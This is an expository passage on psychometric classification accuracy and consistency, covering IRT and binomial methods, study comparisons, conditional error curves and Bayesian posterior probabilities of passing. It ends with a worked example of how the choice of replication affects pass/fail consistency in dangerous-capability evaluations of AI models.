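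Lee tried the method on a mathematics test with 35 multiple-choice questions and 18 open ones, taken by 500 pupils. Six combinations of IRT models gave φ values between 0.879 and 0.881. The Livingston–Lewis method gave 0.855, and his earlier multinomial model gave 0.862. On a state science test with four levels, the IRT estimates ranged from 0.734 to 0.753, again higher than those from the other two methods, which were 0.708 and 0.721.

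Lee attributes most of this gap to how the models define a replication. The IRT models assume that each new form has questions with exactly the same properties as the old ones, while the binomial and multinomial models assume a new random sample of questions. The higher figures therefore apply to programmes that match their forms very closely, and are not evidence of less error in the same retest.

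### Decisions on θ and decisions on total scores

Rudner's method estimates how often decisions based on θ are right, while Lee's estimates how often decisions based on total points are right. The two decisions can differ for the same person. Suppose a test has three questions, all with difficulty 0 and c = 0. Two discriminate weakly (a = 0.5) and the third strongly (a = 2). An examinee who gets only the two weak questions right has 2 points and an estimated θ of −0.47. Another who gets only the strong question right has 1 point and an estimated θ of 0.47. If the pass mark is 0 on the θ scale and 2 in points, the first examinee passes on points but fails on θ, and the second does the opposite.

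The same thing happens on real tests. Lathrop (2015), in *Practical Issues in Estimating Classification Accuracy and Consistency with R Package cacIRT*, applied both methods to a 46-question test that more than 2,800 students took in an online undergraduate course. The pass mark was 27 points, equivalent to a θ of 0.0245. Rudner's method gave a γ of 0.879 and a φ of 0.833, and Lee's gave 0.875 and 0.831. A reader could not tell from these nearly equal indices that 192 students, nearly 7% of the group, passed on one scale and failed on the other.

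Lathrop and Cheng (2013), in *Two Approaches to Estimation of Classification Accuracy Rate Under Item Response Theory*, simulated examinees so that they knew each one's true status. The method for decisions based on θ and the method for decisions based on total scores each estimated the accuracy of those decisions well. When the model fitted, decisions based on θ were at least as accurate as those based on total scores. The size of the advantage depended on how far the questions departed from the one-parameter model, in which the total score contains all the information about θ.

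Lathrop recommends classifying by θ if there is evidence that a more complex model fits the data. This is sound advice if only accuracy matters, but it can mean passing someone who answered fewer questions correctly than someone who failed, and a licensing board would have to justify that to the candidate who failed. Adaptive tests leave little choice but to classify by θ, since totals from different sets of questions are not comparable. The index should always match the scale the programme uses for its decisions.

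*A Nonparametric Approach to Estimate Classification Accuracy and Consistency* (Lathrop and Cheng, 2014) replaces the fixed-formula IRT curves in Lee's method with smoothed curves that relate the chance of a correct answer on each question to the total score. The rest of the calculation follows Lee. In simulations, this approach often estimated accuracy better than Lee's method or the Livingston–Lewis method, and it still performed well when ability was not normally distributed. It estimated consistency about as well as Lee's method.

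### Three ways of averaging

All these methods first give an index for one value of θ. To get an index for the group, a programme has to average over many values of θ. *IRT Approaches to Evaluating Psychometric Properties of Scores on Mixed-Format Tests* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2018) describes three ways to choose these values.

- **Assumed distribution (D).** Choose a grid of θ values, such as 41 evenly spaced points, and weight each by its share of an assumed distribution, usually a normal curve.
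- **Examinees' estimates (P).** Calculate the index at each person's estimated θ and take the plain average.
- **Simulated examinees (M).** Draw a large number of θ values at random from the assumed distribution, such as 10,000, and average over those.

Using an assumed ability distribution and simulating examinees should give nearly the same results, because the methods differ only in whether the ability values come from a grid or from random draws. Lee, Kim and colleagues confirm this on three Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for college credit. Both methods depend on the assumed distribution being about right, as Huynh's method depends on the beta curve.

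Averaging over examinees' estimates avoids that assumption. But maximum-likelihood estimates, like Subkoviak's raw proportions, are too spread out, so they tend to make φ too high when the pass mark is near the middle of the group. In irtQ's 20-question example, with two cut scores, switching from an assumed normal distribution to examinees' estimates raised φ from 0.705 to 0.713 with Lee's method and from 0.707 to 0.717 with Rudner's. In Lee's data, the two ways of averaging differed by at most 0.006 in φ but by up to 0.015 in κ.

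The estimates are still the natural choice for reporting on individuals, and Lee suggests them for adaptive tests. For group figures, he tentatively prefers the assumed distribution but says the question needs more study.

Two R packages do these calculations. Lathrop's cacIRT covers Lee's and Rudner's methods and the nonparametric one. *Classification Accuracy and Consistency under Item Response Theory* (Lathrop, 2015) documents it. The irtQ package covers Lee's and Rudner's methods. Both packages can use either an assumed ability distribution or the examinees' ability estimates.

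Perfect and zero scores have no finite maximum-likelihood ability estimate, so users of either package should check how it handles them. cacIRT sets the estimates to 4 and −4. The irtQ example limits them to 5 and −5, and γ from Rudner's method is 0.799 or 0.796, depending on which standard errors the user supplies for those examinees. The irtQ documentation compares Lee's and Rudner's methods using different cut scores for each. With the same cut scores, its results are a γ of 0.793 and a φ of 0.713 for Lee's method, and 0.799 and 0.717 for Rudner's.

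Simulated examinees are most useful when a test measures more than one ability. On an exam with multiple-choice questions and essays, each examinee may have a separate θ for each format. A grid with 41 points per ability then has 1,681 combinations, or 68,921 with three abilities. Some combinations, such as a θ of −3 on multiple choice and 3 on essays, hardly ever occur in real people, and random draws rarely produce them. In a grid, their tiny weights give them little effect on the group average, but Lee, Kim and colleagues found that they clutter the results for individual true scores.

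Ignoring the second ability can matter more than the choice of averaging method. On the Advanced Placement exams, a model with a single θ always gave lower accuracy and consistency than models with separate abilities for the two formats. The gap was smallest in US history, where the formats measured nearly the same thing. *Classification Consistency and Accuracy Indices for Simple Structure MIRT Model* (Liu and Lee, 2025) has since extended the methods of Rudner, Guo and Lee, and two Bayesian methods, to such exams.

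## How closely the methods agree and when they err

These methods give different estimates from the same scores. For a single pass mark, their estimates of φ often differ by only a few percentage points, but their estimates of κ and the two error rates can differ much more.

### Different models on the same tests

Lee and colleagues used ACT's Work Keys tests, which measure job skills, to compare Huynh's model, the four-parameter beta model with binomial errors, and a three-parameter IRT model. The data came from four forms of Locating Information, a 32-question test that sorts people into five levels, and three forms of Applied Mathematics, a 30-question test that sorts them into six. About 3,000 people took each form, except for one mathematics form that 19,158 people took.

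| Form and decision | Index | Huynh's model | Four-parameter beta | IRT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Locating Information A, all five levels | φ | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| | κ | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Locating Information A, level 4 or above | φ | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| | κ | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Locating Information C, all five levels | φ | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| | κ | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
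| Applied Mathematics Y, all six levels | φ | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| | κ | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

The estimates of φ for Locating Information never differed by more than 0.09, and IRT usually gave the highest. The methods differed most on κ. Level 4 on form A required 27 correct answers, and about 8% of people reached that mark. For that decision, φ ranged only from 0.89 to 0.93, but κ ranged from 0.16 to 0.56. Under the IRT model, about six in ten of the people who passed would pass a retest. Under the four-parameter model, just over two in ten would, because the fitted upper limit was below the true pass mark and every pass was therefore attributed to luck.

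The IRT model generally reproduced the observed scores best. On form A, 41.1% of people were at level 3, and the IRT model predicted 39.6%, the four-parameter model 43.2% and Huynh's model 36.1%. This better fit does not show that the IRT model's higher φ is correct, because part of the difference in φ comes from its assumption that new forms match the old exactly. Lee and colleagues point out that real forms are never that alike, so the binomial models' definition of a new form may be more realistic even where IRT fits better.

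*Comparing the Correctness of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory* (Gundula, 2012), a University of Alberta dissertation, found the same ordering. It applied the Livingston–Lewis method, Lee's compound multinomial method and Lee's IRT method to reading and mathematics tests taken by about 128,000 Ontario sixth-graders, and to entrance exams taken by 6,191 applicants to the University of Malawi. On the Malawi verbal reasoning exam, the three estimates of φ were within 0.03 of each other at every pass mark. On the Ontario mathematics test, φ for meeting the provincial standard was 0.865 with Livingston–Lewis, 0.914 with the compound multinomial method and 0.953 with IRT. The Livingston–Lewis estimate implies that 13.5% of pupils would get a different result on a retest, while the IRT estimate implies 4.7%.

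The normal approximation gives a rough check on these figures. The test's reliability was 0.89 and the pass mark was almost exactly at the mean, so φ should be about 0.5 + arcsin(0.89)/180°, or 0.85. The IRT figure of 0.953 would require a reliability of about 0.99, which is hardly credible for a 36-question test. The scores were not perfectly normally distributed, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap, so the IRT figure is probably too high.

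Gundula nevertheless describes all three methods as unbiased, because each method's average estimate from 100 random samples of 1,500 to 6,000 pupils was close to its estimate for the whole population. This shows that the estimates are stable from sample to sample, but a method whose estimates were always 10 points too high would also pass this test.

Yakut and Önen compared the three IRT methods on simulated examinees, whose true abilities they knew. They generated right/wrong answers from the one-, two- and three-parameter models, for tests of 15 and 30 questions, groups of 500 and 1,000, and pass marks of −0.75, 0 and 0.75 on the ability scale. Averaging their results over models, group sizes and pass marks gives these figures:

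| Method | γ, 15 questions | γ, 30 questions | φ, 15 questions | φ, 30 questions | κ, 15 questions | κ, 30 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rudner | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Guo | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Lee | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Doubling the test length changed the indices more than switching methods did, except for κ on the short tests. Group size made almost no difference. Rudner's method had the smallest bias overall. Lee's had the largest for φ and κ, and Guo's had the largest for the false-pass and false-fail rates. Some of Guo's error rates look implausible. In one condition with a pass mark of −0.75, his method gave a false-fail rate of 25.3% and a false-pass rate of 0.9%. About 23% of a normally distributed group is below that mark, so nearly half the group would have to fail to produce those rates.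 Rudner's method gave 10.4% and 4.9% for the same condition.

### Length, pass mark and number of categories

We need the true values of φ and κ to study what affects the indices themselves rather than their estimates. Wan and colleagues calculated these values for the simulated tests described earlier. They created a pool of 10,000 right/wrong and 1,000 graded questions, drew two random forms from it, gave both to 1,000 simulated examinees and counted how many got the same result on each. They did this 1,000 times for each kind of test and averaged the results. The figures below are for tests on which both kinds of question measure the same ability. The pass marks are percentages of the maximum score, and the group's mean score was close to 65%.

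| Right/wrong + graded questions | φ, mark 65% | κ, mark 65% | φ, mark 80% | κ, mark 80% | φ, four categories | κ, four categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 + 2 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 50 + 5 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| 100 + 10 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 200 + 10 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.66 |

Longer tests are more reliable, so both indices increase down every column, but with diminishing returns. At the 65% mark, making the test about eight times as long reduces the share of changed results only from 25% to 11%.

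A longer test can have a lower φ if the added questions put more examinees near the pass mark. When the two kinds of question measured only loosely related abilities, adding three graded questions to the shortest test lowered φ at a 50% mark from 0.847 to 0.831. The added questions were harder, so the 50% mark moved from the 16th percentile of the group to the 21st, where more examinees scored close to it. κ rose from 0.35 to 0.47, in line with the longer test's higher reliability.

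Moving the pass mark away from the bulk of the group raises φ because fewer people are close enough to it for error to change their result. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2017), in *Using Procedure Based on Item Response Theory to Evaluate Classification Consistency Indices*, show this with Lee's IRT method and three simulated groups of 2,000. In a group bunched towards the upper end of the ability scale, φ was 0.886 at the lower of two pass marks and 0.839 at the higher. In a group bunched towards the lower end, it was 0.840 at the lower mark and 0.879 at the higher.

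Their results also show that adding categories lowers φ. In a normally distributed group, φ was 0.827 with either pass mark alone and 0.670 with both. Results change for 17.3% of examinees with either mark alone and for 33.0% with both, which is close to the sum of 34.6%. The shares nearly add up because few examinees are close enough to both marks to cross either one. A programme can therefore quickly estimate φ for several levels by adding the shares of changed results at the separate marks and subtracting the total from 1.

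As the five-examinee example showed, κ can fall as the pass mark moves away from the group, even while φ rises. The reason is easiest to see if κ is written in terms of disagreement:

κ = 1 − (share of results that change) / (share that would change by chance)

The earlier 20-item test has a mean of 10, a reliability of 0.714 and symmetrical scores. With a pass mark of 9, 36.4% of the group fail. If the test were repeated, 22.5% of results would change, compared with 2 × 0.364 × 0.636 = 46.3% by chance alone, so φ is 0.775 and κ is 1 − 22.5/46.3 = 0.51. With a pass mark of 3, only 2.4% fail. On a repeat test, 3.4% of results would change, compared with 4.7% by chance, so φ rises to 0.966 but κ drops to 1 − 3.4/4.7 = 0.28.

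Half of the results that change on a retest go from fail to pass. With the pass mark at 9, these are 11.25% of the group, so about 31% of those who fail would pass a retest. With the mark at 3, they are 1.7% of the group, or about 70% of those who fail. At that mark, φ is high because many examinees were never in danger of failing, but κ is low because the test poorly identifies the few who do fail. κ is more informative if the test is meant to find those few.

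κ doesn't always move against φ, though. In Zhang and colleagues' two skewed groups, the pass mark with the higher φ also had the higher κ, probably because neither mark was extreme enough for chance agreement to dominate.

### Questions that depend on each other

Questions that share a reading passage, diagram or data table often violate the assumption that an examinee's answers are independent once the true score or ability is fixed. Knowing the passage's topic or misreading the passage affects an examinee's answers to all of its questions.

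The examinee in the earlier example, who has a true proportion of 0.60 on a 20-item test with a pass mark of 14, passes with probability 0.250 if the answers are independent. If the test instead consists of four passages with five questions each, the examinee might have a 0.80 chance of answering correctly on a passage that suits them and a 0.40 chance on one that doesn't, with each passage equally likely to be of either kind. The true proportion is still 0.60, but the error variance rises from 4.8 to 8.0. The probability of passing rises to 0.308, so the chance of correctly failing the examinee falls from 0.75 to 0.69.

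Dependence between questions can lower or raise consistency, depending on the retest. If the retest uses new passages, the probability of getting the same result twice falls from 0.625 to 0.574. If its passages suit the examinee exactly as well as the first ones did, the probability rises to 0.717, because the passages then help or hurt the examinee equally on both tests. Dependence can therefore make decisions both less accurate and more consistent.

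An analysis that ignores the dependence between questions on the same passage will usually miss the extra error. Answers to these questions correlate partly because of the passage, and coefficients such as alpha count that correlation as evidence of true differences between examinees. Li (2017) notes in *An Information-Correction Method for Testlet-Based Test Analysis* that IRT models also often underestimate the measurement error in ability when they treat such questions as independent.

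Deng's (2011) dissertation, *Evaluating IRT- and CTT- based methods of estimating classification consistency and accuracy*, tested three methods in four simulation studies, partly to see how dependence between questions affects the indices. The methods were Livingston–Lewis, Lee's IRT method and the Hambleton–Han method, which uses a fitted IRT model to simulate examinees' scores on two parallel forms. This dependence lowered the true γ, and all three methods overestimated it. Estimates of φ were affected much less, although the two IRT methods became less dependable when the dependence was strong. One would expect this pattern if passage effects carried over to the simulated retest, as in the second case above.

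One remedy is to treat each passage as a single question graded from 0 to 5. Dependence within a passage then no longer violates the independence assumption, and methods for graded questions still apply. But a 20-question test becomes a four-question test, which more accurately reflects how much independent evidence it provides but leaves little data for fitting a model.

### Models that do not fit

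Deng found that when an IRT model fit badly, the true γ was lower and the estimates of it were too high, as with dependence. Guessing is one way this can happen. Take a multiple-choice question with a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.20. An examinee with a θ of −1 gets it right with probability 0.415, and the question provides information of 0.10 about that examinee. A one-parameter model that matched the same probability would put the information at 0.415 × 0.585 = 0.24. On a test of such questions, the calculated standard error would be about two-thirds of its correct size, and decisions about weak examinees would look more accurate than they are.

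In Yakut and Önen's simulations, the largest bias from a wrong model came from fitting the one-parameter model to data that included guessing. The bias was smallest when they fitted a slightly more complex model than the data needed. The more complex model is therefore the safer choice when it is unclear which model is right and the group is large enough to fit it.

Chau (2018), in *Evaluating the correctness of IRT-based methods in computing classification consistency and accuracy*, found more reassuring results. Chau fitted models that were too simple and then applied the methods of Rudner, Guo and Lee to tests with one pass mark. The indices stayed close to their true values when the mark was at or near the point where the test had the most information. This is compatible with Deng's result, because most pass/fail errors happen near the mark, and a model can describe examinees there well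 and still be wrong elsewhere. However, Chau also found that the wrong model changed the pass rate. The indices were roughly right about the decisions the programme was making, but a good γ does not show that some of those decisions differed from the ones a correct model would have led to.

The corresponding weak point of the Livingston–Lewis method is the reliability coefficient. Deng found that the method consistently underestimated φ with coefficient alpha and did noticeably better with stratified alpha, which treats the parts of a test separately. Alpha tends to be too low when a test combines parts that measure somewhat different things, which makes the estimates too pessimistic. However, alpha makes them too favourable when new forms vary in difficulty. Which error is larger depends on the test, so a programme can't assume that alpha will give cautious estimates.

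### When several methods give the same answer

It is tempting to trust an estimate more when a second method confirms it. Wan and colleagues' simulations include a clear case where that would be a mistake. Besides calculating true values, they applied four methods to 100 random forms of each kind of test. These are the results for the shortest test (25 right/wrong and 2 graded questions) when the two kinds of question measured loosely related abilities:

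| Index and pass mark | True value | Normal approximation | Livingston–Lewis | Bootstrap | Compound multinomial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| φ, 65% | 0.696 | 0.707 | 0.706 | 0.768 | 0.768 |
| κ, 65% | 0.397 | 0.379 | 0.382 | 0.521 | 0.521 |
| φ, 80% | 0.873 | 0.893 | 0.883 | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| κ, 80% | 0.282 | 0.281 | 0.176 | 0.460 | 0.459 |

The bootstrap and compound multinomial methods agree almost to the third decimal, and at the 65% mark both overestimate φ by 0.07 and κ by 0.12. Both have the bias of raw proportions described earlier, so running the second method after the first only checks the programming.

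The normal approximation and Livingston–Lewis did much better here, except that Livingston–Lewis gave a low κ at the 80% mark, which Wan and colleagues could not explain. The two methods also agree with each other because both take the spread of true scores from a reliability coefficient and assume a smooth distribution for the group. The simulated scores were close to bell-shaped, which suited both methods. Wan and colleagues warn against expecting the same accuracy with strongly skewed scores, such as those on a licensing exam that most candidates pass.

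In Deng's study, too, Lee's method and the Hambleton–Han method gave nearly identical results in every condition, including those in which both overestimated γ. Both start from the same fitted IRT model and assume independent answers, so dependence between questions biases them equally.

Agreement between methods is better evidence of accuracy when they would go wrong in different ways. In these simulations, the compound multinomial method came close to the normal approximation after the Brennan–Lee correction. The compound multinomial method assumes no particular distribution of true scores, while the normal approximation ignores the individual answers. A skewed group would distort the normal approximation more, so a close match on real data suggests that the shape of the distribution is not causing a serious error.

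The strongest check on φ is a real second form, as in the comparison of matched 31-question forms described earlier. There is no such check for γ, and dependence and misfit inflated γ the most in Deng's simulations.

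## The chance of error for one examinee near the pass mark

Classification accuracy, γ, is an average over a group, and an examinee near the pass mark has a much higher than average risk of a wrong result. *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* compares a student who has mastered 90% of the learning objectives with one who has mastered 72%, when the pass mark is 70%. Both should pass, but under the binomial model the stronger student has a 0.2% chance of failing the earlier 20-item test and the weaker one has a 32% chance.

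### The error curve of the 20-item test

A conditional error curve plots the chance of a wrong result against the true score. For people below the true pass mark this is the chance of passing, and for everyone else it is the chance of failing. With a pass mark of 14 and a true pass mark of 0.70, the curve runs through these points:

| True proportion | Correct result | Chance of a wrong result |
| --- | --- | --- |
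| 0.40 | Fail | 0.006 |
| 0.50 | Fail | 0.058 |
| 0.60 | Fail | 0.250 |
| 0.65 | Fail | 0.417 |
| Just below 0.70 | Fail | 0.608 |
| 0.70 | Pass | 0.392 |
| 0.75 | Pass | 0.214 |
| 0.80 | Pass | 0.087 |
| 0.90 | Pass | 0.002 |

The curve is almost flat at both ends and rises steeply towards the pass mark. It drops suddenly at the mark, where the correct result changes from fail to pass.

If true proportions in the group are spread evenly from 0 to 1, γ for this test is 0.92. But the 20% of examinees within ten percentage points of the pass mark get the wrong result 32% of the time, compared with 2.4% for everyone else.

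An examinee just below 0.70 is more likely to get the wrong result than the right one. Their expected score is just under 14, but scores are whole numbers, and they score 14 or more 61% of the time. Magnano, Tannoia and Andrà (2013), in *A priori reliability of tests with cut score*, simulated this effect on a 10-question test with a pass mark of 6, using the one-parameter IRT model. An expected score of 6 corresponds to an ability of 0.20, so examinees with an ability of 0.17 should have failed, but they passed 62% of the time. Rudner's normal curves give a 48% chance of error for these examinees, and can never give one above 50%.

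If a programme chose its pass mark in points, Magnano and colleagues suggest placing the true pass mark where the chance of passing is 0.5. On the 20-item test, that is a true proportion of about 0.67. Nobody's chance of a wrong result would then exceed 0.5. The same people would pass, so this only makes sense if the programme had not already decided what level of knowledge it requires.

### What a longer test can do

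Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, simulated multiple-choice exams with five options per question. Each examinee knows an answer with probability k and otherwise guesses, and should pass if k is at least 0.5. Classification accuracy reached 90% after 24 questions when k was spread evenly from 0 to 1, but took 71 questions when k was concentrated around 0.5.

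Their results for single levels of k are much less reassuring. An examinee with a k of 0.45 got the wrong result 45% of the time with 20 questions and 40% of the time with 30, so a 24-question test that is 90% accurate overall is nearly as likely to be wrong as right for this person. With 300 questions, the error rate fell to 9%. But for an examinee with a k of exactly 0.5, it rose from 40% with 20 questions to 47.5% with 300. This examinee's expected score is the pass mark, so although more questions bring the scores closer to it, about half still fall below.

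Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, prove the same result for factories that approve a process when a quality index reaches a fixed threshold. If the true index equals the threshold, the chance of approval approaches one half as the sample grows. The range around the threshold where the decision is uncertain shrinks at the same rate as the standard error. For a test, halving that range takes four times as many questions, and examinees close enough to the pass mark remain inside it however long the test is.

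### Short clinical scales

Psychologists and doctors often use tests of 15 questions or fewer, partly because patients may be too ill or confused for longer ones. In *On the Consistency of Individual Classification Using Short Scales*, Emons, Sijtsma and Meijer (2007) calculated how many people such tests classify dependably, meaning correctly on at least 90% of repetitions. They used IRT models with a normally distributed trait and tests of 6 to 40 questions. In the main analysis, every question's difficulty was set exactly at the cut score, so that the questions were most informative there. The cut score put 5% to 50% of people in the group needing treatment.

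The table gives the share of people needing treatment whom a test of right/wrong questions classified dependably. A six-question test had a reliability (coefficient alpha) of about 0.60 with the weaker questions and about 0.80 with the stronger ones.

| Questions | Weaker, 50% need treatment | Weaker, 5% need treatment | Stronger, 50% need treatment | Stronger, 5% need treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
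| 6 | 46% | 17% | 66% | 33% |
| 12 | 61% | 31% | 76% | 48% |
| 20 | 70% | 42% | 82% | 58% |
| 40 | 79% | 55% | 87% | 71% |

Emons and colleagues say in summary that short tests classify at most half of a group consistently. That limit is too low for the stronger questions when half the group needs treatment, but it is about right or even too high when few people do. Using a five-point answer scale helped little. With six weaker questions and half the group needing treatment, it raised the share classified consistently from 46% to 52%.

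On the six-question test with weaker questions, everyone with a true score between about 1.5 and 4.5 falls short of the 90% standard. This interval covers half of the scale. With 40 questions, it runs from 16 to 24, a fifth of the scale. Emons and colleagues advise using short tests only for people outside the interval, and using at least 20 questions, preferably 40, for important decisions. The first recommendation is hard to follow exactly because the interval refers to true scores, and clinicians have only observed scores. For example, someone with a true score of 4, which is inside the six-question interval, gets all six questions right about 9% of the time.

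### Three error rates and Bayes' rule

The false-pass rate is a share of all examinees, and it is easy to confuse with two other quantities. In the earlier four-question example, false passes make up 0.174 of the group, 0.750 of the group is truly below the mark, and 0.400 of the group passes.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all examinees who are false passes | 0.174 / 1 | 0.174 |
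| Chance that someone truly below the mark passes | 0.174 / 0.750 | 0.232 |
| Chance that someone who passed is truly below the mark | 0.174 / 0.400 | 0.435 |

A pupil who hasn't learned the material has a 23% chance of passing this test. An employer looking at a certificate from it should worry about the share of passes that are false, which is 43.5%, compared with 10.8% on Rudner's 50-question test.

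Bayes' rule converts the chance that someone below the mark passes into the chance that someone who passed is below it:

Pr(below | pass) = Pr(pass | below) · Pr(below) / Pr(pass)

The vertical bar means "given". The rule holds because there are two ways to calculate the share of people who are below the mark and pass. One can start from everyone below and take those who pass, or start from everyone who passes and take those below. In the example, people truly at or above the mark pass with probability 0.904, so

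Pr(pass) = 0.232 × 0.75 + 0.904 × 0.25 = 0.40

Pr(below | pass) = 0.232 × 0.75 / 0.40 = 0.435

The share of passes that are false depends heavily on who takes the test. Suppose the probability of passing stays at 0.232 for examinees truly below the mark and 0.904 for the rest. If 90% of the group is truly below the mark, 70% of passes are false, but if only 10% of the group is below it, fewer than 3% of passes are false.

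In practice the 0.232 would also change, because it is an average over people at different distances below the mark. In the earlier divided class, everyone who should fail is far below the mark, and their chance of passing is 0.032. Only the conditional error curve stays the same from group to group, because each point on it refers to a single true score.

Even a rule that ignores the test can be highly accurate. Lee and Harris report Johnson and Sinharay's warning that an examinee's estimated probability of correct classification can mislead readers who don't know how common mastery is. If 95% of a population are masters, passing everyone is right 95% of the time. False passes are only 5% of the group and 5% of all passes, even though every nonmaster passes.

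Johnson and Sinharay (2018), in *Measures of Agreement to Assess Attribute‐Level Classification Accuracy and Consistency*, proposed new measures for tests that classify pupils as masters or nonmasters of separate skills. In their simulations, these measures rose when the population was more varied and when the questions discriminated better, as a measure of reliability should. The existing agreement measures did not show that pattern.

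### The posterior probability of passing

Examinees often know their exact score, which Bayes' rule can also use. In 2005, Howard Wainer and colleagues proposed a curve they called the posterior probability of passing. The posterior distribution describes what one believes about an examinee's ability after combining the test answers with a prior distribution, which describes the abilities considered likely beforehand. Lee and Harris explain that the method draws many values at random from the posterior distribution and calculates the share above the pass mark.

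*Using posterior distributions to evaluate passing scores* (Wainer, Bradlow and Wang, 2007) uses the curve to check how well a passing score suits the test, which a reliability coefficient does not show. For example, a passing score suits the test badly if it is well below the difficulty of the available questions.

With the beta-binomial model, no random draws are necessary. For the 20-item test, in the group with a mean of 10 and a reliability of 0.714, the probabilities are:

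| Score | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability that the true proportion is at least 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.86 |

An examinee who just passes with 14 correct has only a 27% chance of having a true proportion correct of 0.70 or more. Only 13% of the whole group is at or above that mark, so most scores of 14 come from examinees below it who had some luck.

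A programme can leave such cases undecided. *Revisiting reliability and measurement precision* describes a region of uncertainty, such as probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6, in which an examinee counts as neither master nor nonmaster. Here it would cover scores of 15 and 16, and the programme could give those examinees more questions. The idea goes back at least to Allan Birnbaum's work in the 1960s. According to Magnano and colleagues, he set one ability level as definitely low and another as definitely high, and counted neither a pass nor a fail as an error for anyone in between.

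### Should the group count?

The posterior probability depends on other people's scores as well as the examinee's own. With 15 correct, an examinee has a 42% chance of truly belonging above the mark in the group averaging 10, and a 61% chance in the earlier high-scoring group, which averages 13.3. A programme that passed everyone with a probability above 50% would therefore give examinees in the two groups different results for the same score. Kelley's regressed estimates for them would also differ, at 0.679 and 0.719.

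The main argument for using the group is that it improves accuracy. In the lower-scoring group, the 50% rule would raise the pass mark from 14 to 16 and γ from 0.875 to 0.912. It also makes sense to rely more on prior information when the evidence about a person is weak. Dorst's *Bayesian Injustice* gives the example of a recommendation letter that would raise an applicant's estimated chances from 50% to 80% if the reader knew the writer was reliable. A reader who doesn't know how reliable the writer is should raise the estimate only to about 60%. Leaving the group out isn't neutral either, because a calculation from the likelihood alone treats all ability levels as equally common.

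The argument against is that gaining the extra accuracy means failing more able people in the lower-scoring group. With a pass mark of 14, 19% of those who should pass would fail, and with a pass mark of 16, half would. An examinee with a true proportion of 0.75 would pass 41% of the time in the lower-scoring group and 62% of the time in the higher-scoring one. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) describes the general mechanism, in which uncertainty pulls predictions towards the average, so people of equal ability get systematically different predictions if their groups have different averages.

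Using base rates for social groups also raises moral and legal objections. *Statistically inaccurate and morally unfair judgments via base rate intrusion* accepts that group base rates make judgements of individuals more accurate, but notes that people consider their use unfair and that it can be illegal. In the experiments in *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, participants criticised somebody who used group membership to judge two people differently for identical behaviour, and paid to punish that person, but then made the same unequal judgements themselves.

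Choosing a prior is also difficult in practice, because every examinee belongs to many groups, such as a school, a region and a year of entry, and each would give a different prior. It is unclear which group an AI model would belong to. Linacre points out that Bayesian ability estimates can be more or less spread out than maximum-likelihood ones, depending on the prior. A programme could instead base the prior on the student's own earlier scores. This would avoid judging students by other people's results, but it could underestimate a student who has improved quickly.

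For the pass/fail decision, the case against using information about the group seems stronger than the case for it. Candidates can reasonably expect equal scores to earn equal results, and a programme worried about false passes can raise the pass mark for everyone. Estimates of how many passes are false need to take the group into account, because the answer depends on it. Lee similarly advises using the corrected estimate for group figures and the raw proportion for individuals.

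An individual score report can describe uncertainty without using a prior. For an examinee with 14 correct, it could state that someone with a true proportion of 0.65 would get 14 or more correct 42% of the time, and someone with 0.75 would do so 79% of the time. It could not give the probability that the examinee's true proportion is above the pass mark, because that requires an assumption about how common each true proportion is among examinees.

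## What counts as a retest of an AI model

An AI model that starts every run with an empty memory can be retested without the problems that arise in retesting people. An evaluator can give it the same test a hundred times and measure φ directly by counting how often the pass/fail decision changes, instead of estimating φ from one run.

The evaluator still has to choose what counts as a replication. They can run the same tasks again, draw new tasks from the same domain, reword the prompt (the instructions the model receives), or change the agent set-up. The set-up, also called a harness or scaffold, is the program around the model that gives it tools and passes back the results. What counts as error depends on this choice, so the same model can have several values of φ.

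### Forty tasks and a flag at 22

Suppose a test for a dangerous capability has 40 tasks, and a developer flags any model that succeeds on at least 22 (55%). One model has a 0.95 chance of success on each of 20 tasks and a 0.05 chance on each of the other 20. Its true success rate is 50%, so flagging it would be an error.

If the evaluator reruns the same tasks, the number of successes X has variance

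Var(X) = Σ p_j(1 − p_j) = 40 × 0.0475 = 1.9

where p_j is the chance of success on task j. The model nearly always gets the same result on each task, so its total stays close to 20. It reaches 22 on 12.6% of reruns. (A normal approximation gives 14%.)

Now suppose the evaluator draws 40 fresh tasks each time from a large pool, half of them easy for this model and half hard. One draw might contain 23 easy tasks and another only 17. The variance becomes

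Var(X) = n · p̄(1 − p̄) = 40 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10

where p̄ is the average chance of success in the pool. This is the binomial error model again. The extra 8.1 comes from differences in difficulty between tasks, which a rerun holds fixed.

| Replication | Variance of successes | Chance of a wrong flag | φ for this model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same 40 tasks | 1.9 | 12.6% | 0.78 |
| 40 fresh tasks | 10 | 31.8% | 0.57 |

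The evaluator also can't learn from reruns whether the draw was lucky. With 22 easy tasks and 18 hard ones, this model would be flagged on 60% of reruns, and with 18 easy and 22 hard, on 1%. Even if the evaluator averaged unlimited reruns of each draw, 21% of draws would still lead to a wrong flag, because they contain 23 or more easy tasks. Running 80 fresh tasks once each would lead to a wrong flag about as often, 22% of the time.

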